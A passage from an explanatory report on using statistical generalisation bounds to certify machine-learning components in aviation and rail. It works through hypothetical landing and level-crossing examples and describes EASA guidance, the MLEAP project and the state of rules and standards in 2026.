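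2. List the ways in which the component can fail, and choose error measures that reflect the resulting hazards.
3. Convert the measured errors into a probability for each kind of failure.
4. Calculate a generalisation bound and add it as a margin.
5. Work out how the later processing changes the failure probabilities.
6. Look for operating conditions with unusually high errors, and restrict or redesign the system to deal with them.
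7. Derive the safety requirements.

If the margin is too wide for the safety target, the applicant can constrain the training further to get a tighter bound, or change the design of the surrounding system.

In a hypothetical landing system, a network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and a monitor compares the estimate with satellite navigation. Each landing approach is one trial, and the network fails if its error is large enough to mislead the pilot.

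- The network completes 13,809 held-out approaches without a failure, so it fails in at most one approach in 1,000, with δ = 10⁻⁶.
- The monitor detects all of 1,375 representative network failures, so it misses at most one in 100, with the same δ.
- By multiplication, the pilot receives misleading guidance without a warning in at most one approach in 100,000. The union bound gives a confidence of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶.
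- If flights last two hours on average and each has one approach, the rate is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

This would be low enough for a major failure but 50 times too high for a hazardous one. As with tests of a verified backup, the engineers would also have to stage realistic failures for the monitor to detect.

A hazard analysis normally has a place for a failure probability but none for δ. One way to include δ is to bound the probability that a component passes its test and then fails on the next trial. If its true failure probability is at most ε, the next trial fails with probability at most ε. If it is above ε, the component passes the test with probability at most δ. The combined probability is therefore at most ε + δ. A δ of 10⁻⁶ adds almost nothing to an ε of 0.001, but it is 1,000 times a target of 10⁻⁹. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰ takes only two thirds more trials, so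 ε is still the main obstacle to meeting such a target.

The processing in step 5 often combines many images into one estimate. A filter that averages over a second can remove brief errors, but it won't help if the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway throughout the approach. A test that counts whole approaches with the filter running includes the filter's effect on both kinds of error.

EASA also cautions that generalisation bounds apply to averages, which is one reason to look in step 6 for conditions where errors are high. An applicant who finds that the network has high errors in low sun knows where to improve it or restrict its use.

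### The MLEAP project

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project to find practical ways to meet its objectives. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1.475 million. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a French company that specialises in verifying AI systems. EASA (2024) listed LM-04 and LM-14 among the objectives for the project's work on generalisation.

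The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reviews the known families of generalisation bounds, updating a classification from the landing study. The consortium warns about bounds that estimate complexity from *norms*, which measure the size of a network's weights. Some of these measures tend to give better scores to networks that do worse on new data. An upper bound based on such a measure can still be true, but a team that used it to choose between networks could pick the wrong one. The consortium also found that teams often split their data badly or choose unsuitable error measures.

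The project used three aviation tasks:

| Task | Performance target |
|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions | At most 10% of words wrong |
| Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy in detecting damage |
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | Reproduce the advice in existing lookup tables |

These tasks need quite different evidence. If the damage target means finding 95% of damaged areas, 59 independent examples with no misses are enough at 95% confidence, and 270 are enough at δ = 10⁻⁶. The test can be this small because the target allows one miss in 20. A maintenance process that needs a much lower miss rate would therefore require further checks by inspectors.

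In the transcription task, words from the same speaker are not independent samples, just as frames from the same video are not. So a test with 10,000 words from 20 controllers has only 20 independent trials for errors caused by a controller's accent.

ACAS Xu is unusual because its lookup tables contain the correct advice for a finite list of situations. Engineers can compare the network with every entry, so they don't need a statistical bound on how often its advice differs from the tables. They still need other evidence about situations between the entries and about whether following the advice prevents collisions.

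### Showing that the data represent the operating conditions

A bound must refer to stated operating conditions. EASA distinguishes between the *operational domain* of the whole system and the *operational design domain* (ODD) of the learned component. For the landing system, the ODD might include the visibility, the angle of approach and the width of the runway. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a method for defining these domains because they found that developers had no further guidance on this.

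A PAC guarantee depends on how often each operating condition occurs, so stating the ranges in the operational design domain (ODD) is not enough. A test set could lie entirely inside the ODD and still contain far too few approaches in haze.

EASA asks applicants to check that the test set covers the whole ODD and evaluate performance for every pair of ODD parameters. This is a good way to find gaps, but covering a pair takes far fewer tests than bounding its failure rate. With ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain and darkness, there are 180 pairs of settings, and six well-chosen landing approaches can cover them all. Bounding the failure probability at 0.001 for every pair, with a joint δ of 10⁻⁶, would take about 19,000 failure-free approaches per pair, although one approach can count towards several pairs.

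EASA also requires the test data to share no data points with the training and validation data. That rule alone does not make the test data independent, since neighbouring images from one landing count as different data points and could be split between the sets. The applicant should therefore divide the data by landing, and possibly by airport, before training begins.

EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at the limits of what the aircraft can do. The added data helps to find weaknesses but changes the mix of conditions, so an applicant who wants a bound for normal service has to count the representative approaches separately or correct for the change.

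The MLEAP Consortium found no simple test for whether data are complete and representative. It identified more than 15 factors that affect this and tried both academic methods and commercial tools. No method or tool could isolate even some of the factors, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. The results were encouraging overall, but the claim that the test data represent operating conditions still depends partly on judgement, however precisely ε is calculated.

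EASA therefore asks applicants to plan how they will check the system after it enters service. They have to decide which data to record and set thresholds that show whether the original assumptions still hold. The system must also detect inputs outside its ODD. EASA notes that this can be fairly easy for a few numerical readings but much harder for images.

### Rules and standards in 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as a basis for later rules. The agency published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

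In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and *symbolic AI*, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3 systems, which operate with little or no human involvement. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a PAC bound would have to cover whole flights rather than single predictions.

For a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed questions that regulators should ask applicants. One is how the applicant has verified that a model meets its generalisation and robustness requirements. EASA did not prescribe a PAC bound or any other method there.

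As of September, EASA had not yet adopted a general AI rule requiring such bounds. It can still impose requirements on individual projects through *special conditions*, which it writes when existing rules don't cover a new technology. EASA reported in its AI Roadmap 2.0 (2023) that it was already applying its first concept papers to certification projects in this way.

SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation (SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324). In 2024, EASA described this work as still in progress and expected to use it to complete its own guidance on how applicants can comply. Unlike EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration is learning from individual applications and setting out the issues for each project, rather than writing general guidance first.

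In its September 2026 paper, EASA named no approved product whose safety case relies on a PAC-style bound. The Daedalean and MLEAP studies are research, and the concept paper and proposed specifications describe what applicants may have to show. None of them is evidence that a regulator has accepted such a bound for a product in service.

### Tolerable hazard rates

Railway engineers work with a *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest rate at which a dangerous situation is allowed to occur. In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer proposed using learning-theory bounds in hazard analysis and comparing the result with such a rate. Engineers can calculate a hazard rate by multiplying the rate of dangerous situations by the probability that the component fails in one, as with a verified backup.

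In a hypothetical example, a train passes four level crossings an hour, and one crossing in 10,000 has an obstacle on it. If a learned detector misses at most one obstacle in 1,000, the train meets undetected obstacles at an average rate of at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The tolerable rate for signalling functions at the highest integrity level is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, at least 40 times lower than that bound.

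The bound used in the hazard analysis has to come from crossings with obstacles on them. If the engineers counted every crossing as a trial, a detector that always reported a clear track would be wrong at only one crossing in 10,000. Its failure probability would be a tenth of a 0.001 target, yet it would miss every obstacle, and the hazard rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The reliability method by Dong and colleagues divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, it estimates how often inputs from that cell occur in use and how often the classifier gets them wrong, then multiplies the two. The sum over all cells is the overall failure probability. A cell that makes up 1% of use and has a 2% error rate contributes 0.0002 to this total. If that cell later makes up 10% of use, its contribution rises to 0.002. Engineers can update the total without repeating the tests, provided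 the inputs within each cell stay similar.
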